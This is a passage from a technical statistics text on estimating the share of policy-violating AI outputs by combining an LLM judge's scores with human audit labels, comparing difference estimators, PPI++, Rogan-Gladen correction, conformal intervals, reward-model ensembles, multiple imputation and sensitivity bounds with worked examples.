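All of this assumes that each output's score does not depend on which outputs the auditor drew. Suppose instead that the developer trains the judge on the 800 labels until it reproduces every one. All 800 residuals are then zero, so the correction is zero, the estimate is the judge's average score, and the estimated variance is zero, however badly the judge does on the other 9,200 outputs.

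An, Dagdoug and colleagues (2026), in *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data*, give the bias for a score fitted to the sample:

$$E[\hat\theta]-\theta=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\frac{Z_i}{p_i},\,\hat r_i\right).$$

If drawing a violation into the audit raises its score, the covariance is positive and lowers the estimate. A harmless output whose score falls when the auditor draws it has the opposite effect. The two effects are not guaranteed to cancel.

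In their simulations, the larger problem was underestimated variance. They drew 20,000 samples from each of several fixed populations, fitted prediction models to each sample, and computed 95% intervals from the residuals. With a nonlinear relationship and samples of 1,000, regression trees underestimated the variance by 70%, and their intervals covered the true mean only 49.7% of the time. Random forests reached 59.7%. Both methods had better coverage with samples of only 200, at 72% and 76%. Linear regression, which cannot fit individual observations as closely, kept its coverage at 94%.

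Cross-fitting on two random halves of the population brought the flexible methods back to about 94% or 95%. When the sample size is fixed, the halves are not quite independent, because sampling more units in one half means sampling fewer in the other. An and colleagues identify the sampling designs that make the halves independent once the analyst conditions on the number sampled in each. They also prove that their variance estimates are valid for a wide range of learners. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026), which fits the model on part of the sample, calls variance estimation with machine-learning predictors a central open question for survey statisticians.

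AI developers can fit a judge to an audit without training anything. They do so if they read the judge's disagreements with the audit labels and rewrite its prompt, or if they try five judges and keep the one that agrees best with the labels. To avoid this, they can freeze the judge before drawing the sample or use older labels for tuning. Mozer adds that providers often update their models without notice. If one version scores the audited outputs and a later version scores the rest, the audit measures the earlier version's errors rather than those in the published average.

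### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The earlier correction of a flagged share comes from disease screening. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978. In epidemiology, a test's sensitivity is q₁, the share of real cases it detects, and its specificity is q₀, the share of healthy people it clears.

In the example, the audit implies 900 + 176 = 1,076 violations, of which the judge flagged 900, so its sensitivity is 83.6%. It implies 8,924 harmless outputs, of which the judge passed 8,624, so its specificity is 96.6%. The corrected rate, computed before rounding, is

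$$\hat\theta=\frac{0.12-(1-0.966)}{0.836+0.966-1}=10.76\%.$$

The audit counts must be weighted because the auditor deliberately oversampled flagged outputs, so the raw counts contain too many correct detections and too many false alarms. In the raw counts, the judge flagged 300 of 308 violations and passed 392 of 492 harmless outputs, for an apparent sensitivity of 97.4% and specificity of 79.7%. Those figures give a violation rate of −10.8%.

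The two methods agree exactly because the weighted audit contains the same share of flagged outputs as the full set. When the shares differ by chance, the methods correct for the difference by different amounts. Write ȳ_A for the share of violations in a simple random audit, s̄_A for the share of flags in it and s̄ for the share of flags among all outputs. Each method is then a version of

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar y_A+\lambda\,(\bar s-\bar s_A).$$

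Suppose a simple random audit of 800 outputs happens to include 104 flagged ones instead of the expected 96. Humans find 78 violations among those 104 and 14 among the other 696. In the audit, 11.5% of outputs are violations and 13% are flagged, compared with 12% flagged among all outputs.

| Method | λ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 11.5% |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.73 | 10.8% |
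| Difference estimator | 1 | 10.5% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.23 | 10.3% |

In this audit, 75% of the flagged outputs and 2% of the unflagged ones are violations. If the share of flagged outputs is one percentage point too high, the share of violations therefore rises by about 0.73 points, so the right correction factor, λ, is 0.73. PPI++, a second version of prediction-powered inference, estimates λ from the data. Mozer identifies PPI++ with the generalised regression estimator that survey statisticians already used. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for every fixed λ, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone.

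Rogan-Gladen uses λ = 1/J, where J = q₀ + q₁ − 1 is Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Rogan-Gladen therefore gives a judge's scores more weight as the judge gets worse, whereas PPI++ gives them less.

### Efficiency against robustness

Yiqun Chen and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ has the lowest large-sample variance, followed by the basic difference estimator and then Rogan-Gladen. This is because the variance in the formula above is a quadratic function of λ whose minimum lies between 0 and 1, and 1/J is further from that minimum than 1 is.

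The simulated datasets each had 2,000 outputs, with true rates from 10% to 90%. The judges had sensitivity and specificity between 60% and 80%, and humans labeled 1%, 5% or 10% of the outputs. Intervals from PPI++ were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from the basic version. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

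Chen and colleagues also used 414 to 494 human votes on each of three pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers. They treated 10% of the votes as labelled and had GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 judge all the comparisons. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals from PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. Those from Rogan-Gladen were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which makes them almost useless for estimating a win rate. But the judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and the 41 to 49 labelled votes by themselves would give a simple interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The experiment is good evidence against using Rogan-Gladen with few labels and a poor judge, but it doesn't show that adding such a judge improves on the human votes alone.

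Lee and colleagues accept that Rogan-Gladen can have a higher variance, but recommend it because labelled data often come from an older collection in which violations are more or less common than in the outputs under study. Suppose the developer never audits the 10,000 outputs and instead borrows labels from a set in which half the outputs are violations, and the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets. With plenty of borrowed labels, the difference estimator gives 18.5% and PPI++ gives 24.3%, while Rogan-Gladen still gives 10.8%. The two sets now have different flag rates because they have different violation rates, so dividing the difference in flag rates by J gives the correct difference in violation rates.

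Their main simulation used a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, 1,000 test cases and 200 labelled cases. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, while intervals from raw scores almost never did, except at a few rates. On Chatbot Arena votes for six models, with 10% of the votes as labels, coverage was 95% to 99%. To simulate shifted data, they held the test accuracy at 50% and varied the accuracy in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimator stayed unbiased throughout. With the same sensitivity and specificity as in the main simulation, the difference estimator is 10 points too low when the labelled accuracy is 25% and 10 points too high when it is 75%.

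Lee and colleagues also give the large-sample variance of the corrected rate. With m₁ labelled violations and m₀ labelled harmless outputs, it is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{J^2}\left\{\frac{s(1-s)}{N}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right\}.$$

Scoring more outputs shrinks only the term with N. The factor 1/J² multiplies every term, so a judge with J = 0.2 needs 16 times as many labels as one with J = 0.8 if the other quantities stay the same. The correction can be less precise than human labels alone. If a judge is right 90% of the time on both kinds of output, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is more precise than a plain average of the same number of human labels only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a rate of 10.8%, the judge would have to be right at least 92.5% of the time, and the violations developers worry about are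 often much rarer than that.

A developer who can draw the audit from the outputs under study has no shift to correct for, so the difference estimator or PPI++ is the better choice. Rogan-Gladen is useful when the labels have to come from elsewhere, but then the interval relies on the judge having the same error rates there as on the outputs under study. That assumption replaces the guarantee that random selection would have given.

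### When error rates differ between systems

A judge's error rates may well depend on which system's outputs it reads. Fiedler studied what happens when evaluators measure those rates on one system and reuse them for another. In his simulation, model B was truly 5 points more accurate than model A, and the judge's J was 0.3 for model A. Once J was 0.3 higher for model B, the Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates had more bias and worse coverage than the raw scores.

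He found a more serious failure in real data from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. On the biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The methods gave these differences, in percentage points:

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
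| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong answer much worse and gave it a narrow interval. PPI++ got the direction right but missed the true value. It missed in three of the four biology comparisons that Fiedler ran, which used two judges and two labelling budgets. These misses are weaker evidence against the method than independent misses would be. When the judge is nearly useless, PPI++ falls back on the human labels, so an unlucky draw of labelled questions would push all four estimates the same way.

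On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the data didn't show a clear difference in the judge's J between them. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, the difference in J between systems, and which sources of randomness the interval covers. He treats good values as necessary but not sufficient.

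The difference estimator has the same weakness if an evaluator pools the corrections. Suppose the judge overstates system A's violation rate by 4 points and gets system B's right. With equal numbers of labels from each, a pooled correction subtracts 2 points from both, and the comparison is still 4 points off. Mozer shows that more labels don't reduce this bias. Computing a separate correction for each system removes it but requires auditing each system separately.

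### Learning what a score means

Many judges return a grade instead of a yes or no, and a grade of 8 out of 10 need not correspond to a reference label of 0.8. Chen and colleagues show that the best use of a score is to replace it with the average reference label among outputs that have that score. An evaluator has to estimate these averages from the audit, which adds further uncertainty.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested several ways of accounting for this error in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They had five chatbot configurations answer 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-4.1 nano scored every answer as the cheap judge, and GPT-5 supplied the reference labels at about 16 times the cost. They used a small share of the reference labels to fit a rising curve that predicts the label from the judge's score, then applied the curve to all the answers and averaged the results.

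With 1,000 prompts and 5% of them labelled, the curve rests on only about 50 labels. If it is a little too high for common scores, it is too high for hundreds of answers at once, and averaging doesn't help. In that setting the curve contributed about 90% of the total variance. Landesberg and Narayan compared three intervals over a range of sample sizes:

1. Treating the fitted curve as the truth gave 15% to 52% coverage for nominal 95% intervals.
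2. A jackknife refitted the curve several times, leaving out a different part of the labels each time, and added the variation between the resulting averages to the variance. Coverage rose to 70% to 89%.
3. A bootstrap redrew the prompts, refitted the curve for each redraw, and added an average residual computed with curves that had not seen the answer in question. Coverage was 93% to 99%.

Intervals from raw judge scores without any curve had 0% coverage. The successful procedure is a difference estimator with a cross-fitted score. It changes both the resampling method and the estimate, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement over the jackknife comes from each. Because the procedure redraws prompts, its interval applies to prompts of this kind rather than to a fixed list.

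An evaluator may want to learn the curve on one system and reuse it for others. Landesberg and Narayan recommend labelling 50 to 200 answers from each new system and testing whether the average residual is zero. A rerun of the original model, a larger model, and the original with a different prompt all passed. A system they had instructed to be unhelpful failed, because the curve overstated its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. They advise against reporting an absolute score for that system until the judge is recalibrated.

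Passing the test gives only modest reassurance at the lower end of that range. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, a test with 50 labels misses a bias of 0.05 more than half the time, while a test with 200 labels detects it over 90% of the time. An evaluator who has drawn those labels at random can also add their average residual directly to the estimate and report an interval that reflects how few labels there are.

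Landesberg and Narayan also tested the argument for Rogan-Gladen, and their results support each side of the disagreement under different conditions. On preference data where each answer truly won about half the time, they varied the share of wins in the labelled set from 30% to 70%. Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points, while their own method was 14 points too low at one end of that range and 14 points too high at the other. When the labelled set matched the test set, their method was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.009 against 0.032 for Rogan-Gladen.

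### When the reference labels are wrong

Every method so far treats the reference label as the truth. The audit corrects the judge towards the labels the reviewers would give, so it carries their mistakes into the result without widening the interval. For instance, the coverage figures in *Causal Judge Evaluation* measure how well the method recovers GPT-5's average score, not how close that score is to human opinion.

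Random mistakes don't cancel when labels are yes or no, because a reviewer can only err downwards on a violation and upwards on a harmless output. If each label in the running example had a 2% chance of being wrong, the expected share of violation labels would be 0.98θ + 0.02(1 − θ). Setting this equal to 10.76% gives a true rate of 9.1%, which is below the interval of 9.5% to 12.0%. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction again, applied to the human reviewers instead of the judge.

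Reviewers' mistakes on unflagged outputs distort the estimate most, since each label there counts 22 times. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of harmless outputs as violations, about four of the eight violations they found in that group would be false, and the estimate would be 0.88 points too high. Rechecking only those eight could remove false alarms but not add violations that reviewers missed among the other 392.

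A better check is a second audit inside the first. A more careful panel re-reads a random part of the labelled outputs, and the developer applies the difference estimator again, with the ordinary reviewers' labels as the score and the panel's verdicts as the outcome. This is statistically sound, but the panel must re-read many outputs to give a precise estimate. If it re-reads 40 of the 400 unflagged outputs, each verdict represents 220 outputs, so a single overturned label moves the estimate by 2.2 points. The developer may do better having the panel read the whole unflagged sample and spending less on the flagged one.

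Careful people disagree about how to label some outputs, so the developer has to define the outcome before anyone can estimate it. One option is to let y_i be the share of a stated group of reviewers who would call output i a violation. The label from one reviewer drawn at random from that group is an unbiased estimate of y_i, so the difference estimator is still unbiased, with somewhat more variance. The Chatbot Arena votes fit this description, since a win rate is by definition a share of votes.

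Another option is to count an output as a violation if most of the group would object, but one random reviewer per output is then not enough. Suppose 30% of reviewers would object to each of 1,000 outputs. None is a violation under the majority rule, but single reviewers would mark about 300. Labelling more outputs this way would only make the wrong figure more precise, so the developer needs several reviewers for each disputed output.

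## Can the score's error be covered by a union over many plausible scores?

Retraining a judge many times can produce an interval that accounts for the judge's errors only if the retrained judges' estimates fall on both sides of the truth. A developer who knows propensity score propagation might apply the same procedure to a judge and skip the audit, because careful human labels are expensive and retraining a small judge often costs less. The developer would compute the flagged share from each retrained judge and report the range from the lowest result to the highest.

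### Five retrained judges

Suppose the 10,000 stored outputs contain 1,080 violations, so the true share is 10.8%. The developer trained the judge on older outputs labelled by contractors, who often marked borderline replies as violations when careful reviewers would have passed them. The developer retrains the judge on the same labels with five random seeds, and the five versions flag 11.6%, 11.8%, 12.0%, 12.1% and 12.5% of the stored outputs.

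The union runs from 11.6% to 12.5% and misses the true share. Each version reads every output, so there is no sampling error to add. If the developer adds the textbook margin of 0.64 points anyway, the range starts at 10.96%, which is still above the true share. The five results have a standard deviation of only 0.34 points, but their average is 1.2 points too high because all five versions were trained on the same over-strict labels.

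Retraining more versions widens the union, but the union will include the true value only if the error from the contractors' strictness happens to be small enough. If the results follow a normal distribution, about one version in 5,000 would flag 10.8% or less. A hundred versions would typically span 11.1% to 12.9%. Ten thousand would reach down to about 10.7% and probably include the true value, but not if the contractors' strictness had added two points instead of 1.2. Buying more labels from the same contractors would usually bring the versions closer together without reducing the 1.2-point error, so the union would become narrower and even less likely to contain the true value.

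### Checking the conditions for propagation

The theorems behind propagation guarantee coverage because, with enough regenerated sets of probabilities, at least one gives nearly the same estimate as the true probabilities would. For flexible learners such as boosted trees, each refit uses a different random split of the data, and Heng and colleagues derive this from two conditions on the refits.

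The first condition concerns the oracle estimate, the one an analyst would get from the true probabilities. Some refits must give estimates below the range in which it normally falls, and some must give estimates above that range. The second is stability: a small change in the random split of the data changes the fitted probabilities only slightly. Together, they imply that some refit gives an estimate close to the oracle range, because a series of small changes to the split can lead from a refit below the range to one above it, and the estimates along the way must pass close to the range. The first condition is mild for selection probabilities, since the fraction of refits on either side can be tiny.

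For a judge that scores every output, the oracle range shrinks to the true share, so some versions must land below 10.8% and some above. If each version independently had an even chance of landing on either side, the range of five versions would contain the true share 94% of the time. That figure would fall to 23% if each version had only a 5% chance of landing below the true share, and in the example it is about 0.1%. A judge may well meet the stability condition, but when all versions land on the same side of the true share, stability only keeps them close to the same wrong value.

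Propagation also requires the fitted probabilities in the best refit to approach the true ones in mean square as the population grows. For a judge that answers yes or no, the corresponding quantity is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat r_i-y_i)^2,$$

which is simply the share of wrong verdicts. The condition would therefore require the judge's error rate to approach zero as the developer stores more outputs. In the earlier audit, the judge was wrong on an estimated 4.8% of outputs, and there is no reason for that figure to fall when it reads more of them. False alarms and misses may still cancel in the average, but a version that reports 10.8% for this reason could be far off for any particular topic or country, and the developer couldn't tell which version it was.

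The closest counterpart to ignorability is the assumption that the training labels follow the same standard as the reference labels, which the contractors' labels violate. Selection models have the advantage of being trained on correct data, because who entered a sample is a recorded fact. A judge is trained on people's judgements, which may all share an error that refitting can't reveal.

Random reference labels would change this, but they would also make the union unnecessary, because the difference estimator already works with any one of the five versions. Taking the union of five such intervals would only widen the result.

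### What the spread between versions measures

Write the error in version m's flagged share as A + e_m, where A is the part that all versions have in common. The difference between two versions is then

$$(\theta+A+e_1)-(\theta+A+e_2)=e_1-e_2.$$

The common part A cancels when the versions are compared, so comparing them cannot reveal it. The common part depends on what the developer varies. Training with different seeds shows the effect of the random starting weights and the order of the training data. Resampling the labels shows the effect of having a limited number of them, and rewording the prompt shows how sensitive the judge is to its instructions. The effect of anything the developer holds fixed, such as the contractors' standard, is part of A.

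Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much AI judges have in common. They asked judges which of two responses was better and computed the correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges are wrong on exactly the same pairs. Judges that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. For n judges with average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

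$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Their main panel of ten judges used five open-weight models with two prompts each. With an average correlation of 0.21, the panel is equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges at that correlation cannot raise the equivalent number above 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

More accurate judges can make more similar mistakes. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Mixing very different models raised the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 for six frontier judges to 3.8 when five open-weight judges were added. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three best judges alone. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within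 juries of Qwen3 judges, and finds that mixing model families does not by itself make errors independent when the judges share a prompt.

When estimating a rate, the direction of shared errors matters as much as their number. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implies, contradicts or leaves open another. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such pair. Wrongly calling a pair a contradiction accounted for 51% of the errors on those 51 pairs, although only 16.5% of all pairs were contradictions. If these models were used to estimate the share of contradictions, all nine would therefore overcount on many of these pairs, and the range of their estimates would not show it.

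### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers have retrained reward models in this way for years, mostly to make chatbot training safer. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different seeds. They used a much larger reward model in place of human preferences, and in some runs they mislabelled 25% of the training pairs to imitate disagreement among people. One of their methods gives each response the lowest of its five rewards, which is the lower end of a union over five refits. Another takes the average reward and subtracts a multiple of the variance. When the ensembles picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, their picks scored higher than those of a typical single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

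This success doesn't carry over to the contractors' labels, because over-strict labels push every version in the same direction, while random mislabelling doesn't favour any kind of response. If people prefer response A to response B with probability P and a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the labels favour A with probability 0.25 + 0.5P. That is above one half exactly when P is, so the labels still favour the response people prefer on average.

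*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) varied more of the process. It pretrained a language model five times from scratch and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, agreed with human choices between chatbot replies 69.2% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points between models. Each model therefore disagreed with about 31% of the human choices, which could not be inferred from the spread alone, though part of this is disagreement among the humans themselves.

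The reward models differed more on outputs unlike their training data, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. For summaries of online posts, Eisenstein and colleagues started from a model they had already fine-tuned on example summaries. A larger reward model preferred the summaries picked by an ensemble with different pretraining seeds to the starting model's ordinary output in 90% of cases, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model. But some errors were common to all members. After training against an ensemble, a chatbot wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data, and the members all rewarded this. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data because all members can extrapolate in the same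 wrong way.

They also had to deal with the number c(x) that preference data leave undetermined for each prompt. Two refits may have different values of c(x), so the raw spread of their rewards can be large even if they predict identical preferences. They therefore added a penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each training pair towards zero. This makes the refits comparable, but it sets the level by convention. The spread gives no information about the true level, either before the penalty, when it may be arbitrarily wide, or after it, when it may be close to zero.

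*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods for estimating the part of a reward model's uncertainty that comes from limited preference data: ensembles of small output layers, ensembles of adapters that adjust the whole model, random dropout of parts of the network, and a Bayesian output layer. Each method gives a reward r and an uncertainty u, and the interval is r ± βu, where β is a chosen multiplier. Suppose two responses have reward intervals of 2 ± 0.5 and 1 ± 0.5. The predicted chance that people prefer the first is 73%, and combining the opposite ends of the intervals gives bounds of 50% and 88%.

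The researchers trained models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on up to 273,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of human-checked comparisons. No method was consistently best, and the starting model mattered more than the method. The preference bounds were well calibrated on the models examined, with an average error below 0.01. However, this error measure penalises only bounds that exclude the observed preference rate, so wide bounds can easily score well. It also checks only preferences between two responses, not the rewards of individual responses.

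The Bayesian output layer is the closest relative of propagation's simplest version, which draws new coefficients from a normal distribution around the fitted ones. It represents each response by a list of numbers z and computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. Its uncertainty is

$$u=\sqrt{z'H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\sum_{\text{pairs}}(z^{+}-z^{-})(z^{+}-z^{-})'+\lambda I,$$

where z⁺ belongs to the preferred response in a training pair, z⁻ to the rejected one, and λ controls how strongly the prior pulls the weights towards zero. Swapping z⁺ and z⁻ leaves H unchanged. If the labellers had reversed every single preference, the fitted rewards would change sign and u would stay exactly the same. The formula measures how many comparisons resemble the response in question, and it can't register whether those comparisons were right.

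The spread still helps identify doubtful outputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* finds that dropout, ensembles and conformal intervals generally beat random choice at picking out responses whose predicted rewards are accurate, though their performance varies across datasets and metrics. A developer could therefore use the spread to set the selection probabilities for an audit.

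### Conformal intervals for judges

Conformal prediction uses reference labels. In the basic method, an evaluator collects human ratings for a set of outputs and computes the distance between the judge's score and the human rating for each. With 99 rated outputs and a target of 90%, the evaluator takes the 90th smallest distance, q, and gives each new output the interval from its score minus q to its score plus q. If the rated and new outputs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution, this interval contains the human rating with a probability of at least 90%, however bad the judge is. Choosing the rated outputs at random from the stored ones ensures exchangeability by design.

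Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested nine conformal methods with three AI judges. They calibrated on half of each dataset and tested on the other half, using 30 random splits. On 1,600 news summaries rated from 1 to 5, one of the better methods with GPT-4o mini as the judge gave intervals for consistency that were 0.69 points wide and contained the human rating 90.9% of the time. For coherence, the intervals were 2.62 points wide, about two-thirds of the scale, with 89.6% coverage. On mathematical reasoning, with only about 200 examples in total, coverage fell to 85.1%. Rounding the ends of the intervals to ratings that humans could give raised coverage in most cases.

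The midpoints of the intervals were much closer to the human ratings than the judge's raw scores were. For fluency, the mean squared error fell from 3.9 to 0.44. This improvement comes from the human ratings in the calibration half, so retraining the judge on its old labels would not have produced it.

These intervals are for single outputs, and they don't combine into a narrow interval for an average. Averaging the lower and upper ends of many coherence intervals gives a range still about 2.6 points wide. A difference estimator using the same 800 human ratings could give a much narrower interval. The judge's raw coherence scores had a typical error of 1.3 points, so the average correction from 800 randomly chosen ratings has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × 1.3/√800, or 0.09 points.

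For yes-or-no labels, averaging can also be misleading. If each of 10,000 intervals has a 90% chance of containing the right label, about 1,000 labels may lie outside their intervals. These misses could all be in the same direction, which could put the average off by 10 percentage points even though the intervals have their stated coverage. Sheng and colleagues warn that their intervals are not confidence intervals in the classical sense, and that biased human ratings in the calibration set would bias the intervals too.

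### Multiple imputation

Statisticians have an older way to combine results from several plausible datasets. Donald Rubin developed multiple imputation in the 1970s for surveys with missing answers. The analyst fills in the missing values M times with random draws from a model, computes the estimate each time, and reports the average. The variance of that average is

$$T=W+\left(1+\frac1M\right)B,$$

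where W is the average of the M ordinary variances and B is the variance between the M estimates.

Rubin's rules give an estimate of 12.0% for the five judges. Each judge labels every output, so W is zero, and B is 0.34², or 0.115 squared points. The standard error is √(1.2 × 0.115) = 0.37 points. Because M is small, the rules use a multiplier of 2.78, larger than the usual 1.96, and the interval runs from 11.0% to 13.0%, which also excludes 10.8%.

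A union works only if at least one version is close to the truth, and it ignores how many versions agree. Multiple imputation works only if the versions are centred on the truth and vary by the right amount. A union also keeps widening as the analyst adds versions, while an imputation interval approaches a stable width. With 100 judges that vary as much as these five, the union would be about 1.7 points wide and the imputation interval about 1.35.

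The labels from five retrained judges also fall short of proper imputations in Rubin's sense, which must reflect both uncertainty about the model and the unpredictability of individual labels. Changing the seed produces neither in the right amount. A developer with a random audit could impute properly by drawing the unseen labels of flagged and unflagged outputs at rates consistent with the audited ones. The result would be close to the audit estimate, because the new information again comes from the audit.

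To get versions on both sides of the truth, a developer would have to vary whatever causes the shared error. For example, they could train one judge on labels from the strictest reviewers and another on labels from the most lenient. To rely on the range between the two judges, the developer would have to assume explicitly that the reference standard lies between the two groups of reviewers. Sensitivity analysis lets the developer state this kind of assumption directly, without retraining anything.

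### Limits on hidden bias in selection

Sensitivity analysis replaces an assumption that may be false with a stated limit on how false it can be. Heng and colleagues combine propagation with a widely used version for selection, the marginal sensitivity model. Let e be the chance of selection given the recorded covariates, and e* the chance given those covariates and everything relevant that nobody recorded. The model limits how far their odds can differ:

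$$\frac1\Gamma\;\le\;\frac{e^*/(1-e^*)}{e/(1-e)}\;\le\;\Gamma.$$

Setting Γ = 1 means that ignorability holds. With Γ = 2, hidden factors can at most double or halve the odds. Solving for e* gives

$$\frac{e}{e+\Gamma(1-e)}\;\le\;e^*\;\le\;\frac{\Gamma e}{1-e+\Gamma e}.$$

If e is 0.2, its odds are 0.25. The odds of e* can lie between 0.125 and 0.5, so e* lies between 0.11 and 0.33. A selected unit's weight, which would be 5 under ignorability, can be from 3 to 9.

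Suppose users rated 200 of 1,000 replies, every reply had a 0.2 chance of being rated given its recorded covariates, and 40 of the rated replies were bad. Under ignorability, the estimate is 40 × 5 = 200 bad replies, or 20%. With Γ = 2, it can range from 40 × 3 = 120 to 40 × 9 = 360, or 12% to 36%, before accounting for sampling error. The low end applies if users were more likely to rate bad replies than the covariates suggest, and the high end applies if they were less likely to.

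The analyst usually has to estimate e too, and propagation handles the uncertainty from that estimation. The analyst computes the range that Γ allows for each regenerated set of probabilities, then takes the union of these ranges. If the regenerated values of e run from 0.18 to 0.22, the range in the example widens from 12%–36% to about 11%–40%. Refitting accounts for the limited number of observations, and Γ accounts for a hidden error that would push every refit in the same direction.

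### Limits on a judge's errors

A judge's errors allow an even simpler calculation. Let s be the flagged share, and suppose that at most a fraction a of the flags are false and at most a fraction b of the unflagged outputs are violations. The true share is smallest if the maximum number of flags are false and the judge missed nothing, and largest if every flag is right and the judge missed as many violations as b allows:

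$$s(1-a)\;\le\;\theta\;\le\;s+b(1-s).$$

In the running example, the judge flagged 1,200 outputs and passed 8,800. If at most 30% of the flags are false, at least 840 outputs are violations. If at most 3% of the unflagged outputs are violations, there are at most 1,200 + 264 = 1,464 violations in total. So the true share of violations is between 8.4% and 14.6%. This range is certain to hold if both limits are right, without random sampling or any assumption about how the errors are distributed.

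The range is wide because both error rates can be anywhere from zero to their upper limits. Setting minimum error rates above zero narrows it. If between 20% and 30% of the flags are false and between 1% and 3% of the unflagged outputs are violations, the range shrinks to 9.3%–12.2%. Reading all 1,200 flagged outputs would remove the uncertainty about false flags. If careful reviewers confirmed 900 of them, the share would be at least 9.0% and, with b still at 3%, at most 11.6%.

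A version closer to the marginal sensitivity model limits how much the odds can change. Suppose an earlier study found that 75% of flagged outputs and 2% of unflagged ones were violations, and the developer assumes that the odds of a violation in each group have changed by at most a factor of two. The share of violations is then between 60% and 86% among flagged outputs, between 1.0% and 3.9% among unflagged outputs, and between 8.1% and 13.7% overall.

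The same arithmetic can be used to find what the developer must believe to reach a given conclusion. To claim that more than 10% of the outputs are violations without assuming anything about missed violations, the developer must believe that fewer than 200 of the 1,200 flags, or 17%, are false. To claim that the share is below 15%, the developer must believe that fewer than 300 of the 8,800 unflagged outputs, or 3.4%, are violations, unless some of the flags are known to be false. Readers who doubt the developer's limits can judge whether these figures are plausible.

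### What could justify such limits

The calculated range can miss the true effect if the assumed limits are wrong. Kline and Masten give an example with six people, three of whom received a treatment, and outcomes between 0 and 1. Each person has one observed and one missing potential outcome. If the missing outcomes can take any value from 0 to 1, the average treatment effect is between −0.17 and 0.83. Kline and Masten then assume that the average missing outcome with treatment is within K of the average observed outcome with treatment, and likewise without treatment. With K = 0.2, the effect is between 0.47 and 0.82, which includes the true effect of 0.55. With K = 0.1, the range is 0.57 to 0.77, which excludes the true effect because one of the actual gaps between the missing and observed averages is 0.13.

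Random assignment can still produce an unlucky gap in any particular experiment, so by itself it doesn't narrow the worst-case range. But it determines how often gaps of a given size occur. For each K, Kline and Masten compute the smallest probability, over all possible values of the missing outcomes, that random assignment keeps the gaps within K. Setting K so that this probability is 95% turns the range into a design-based confidence interval that is valid even in very small populations.

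Random audits justify limits on a judge's errors in a similar way. In the earlier audit, reviewers found 100 false flags among 400 flagged outputs and eight violations among 400 unflagged outputs. The exact 95% intervals are 20.8% to 29.6% for the first share and 0.9% to 3.9% for the second. The audit therefore supports the 30% limit used above, but not the 3% limit. Combining the worst ends of both intervals gives a range of 9.2% to 12.9% for the overall violation rate, which contains the true rate at least 90% of the time. The audit's own 95% interval, 9.5% to 12.0%, is narrower because it doesn't assume that both errors are at their worst together. A developer who can audit the outputs under study therefore has little need for such limits, except to allow for mistakes in the reference labels.

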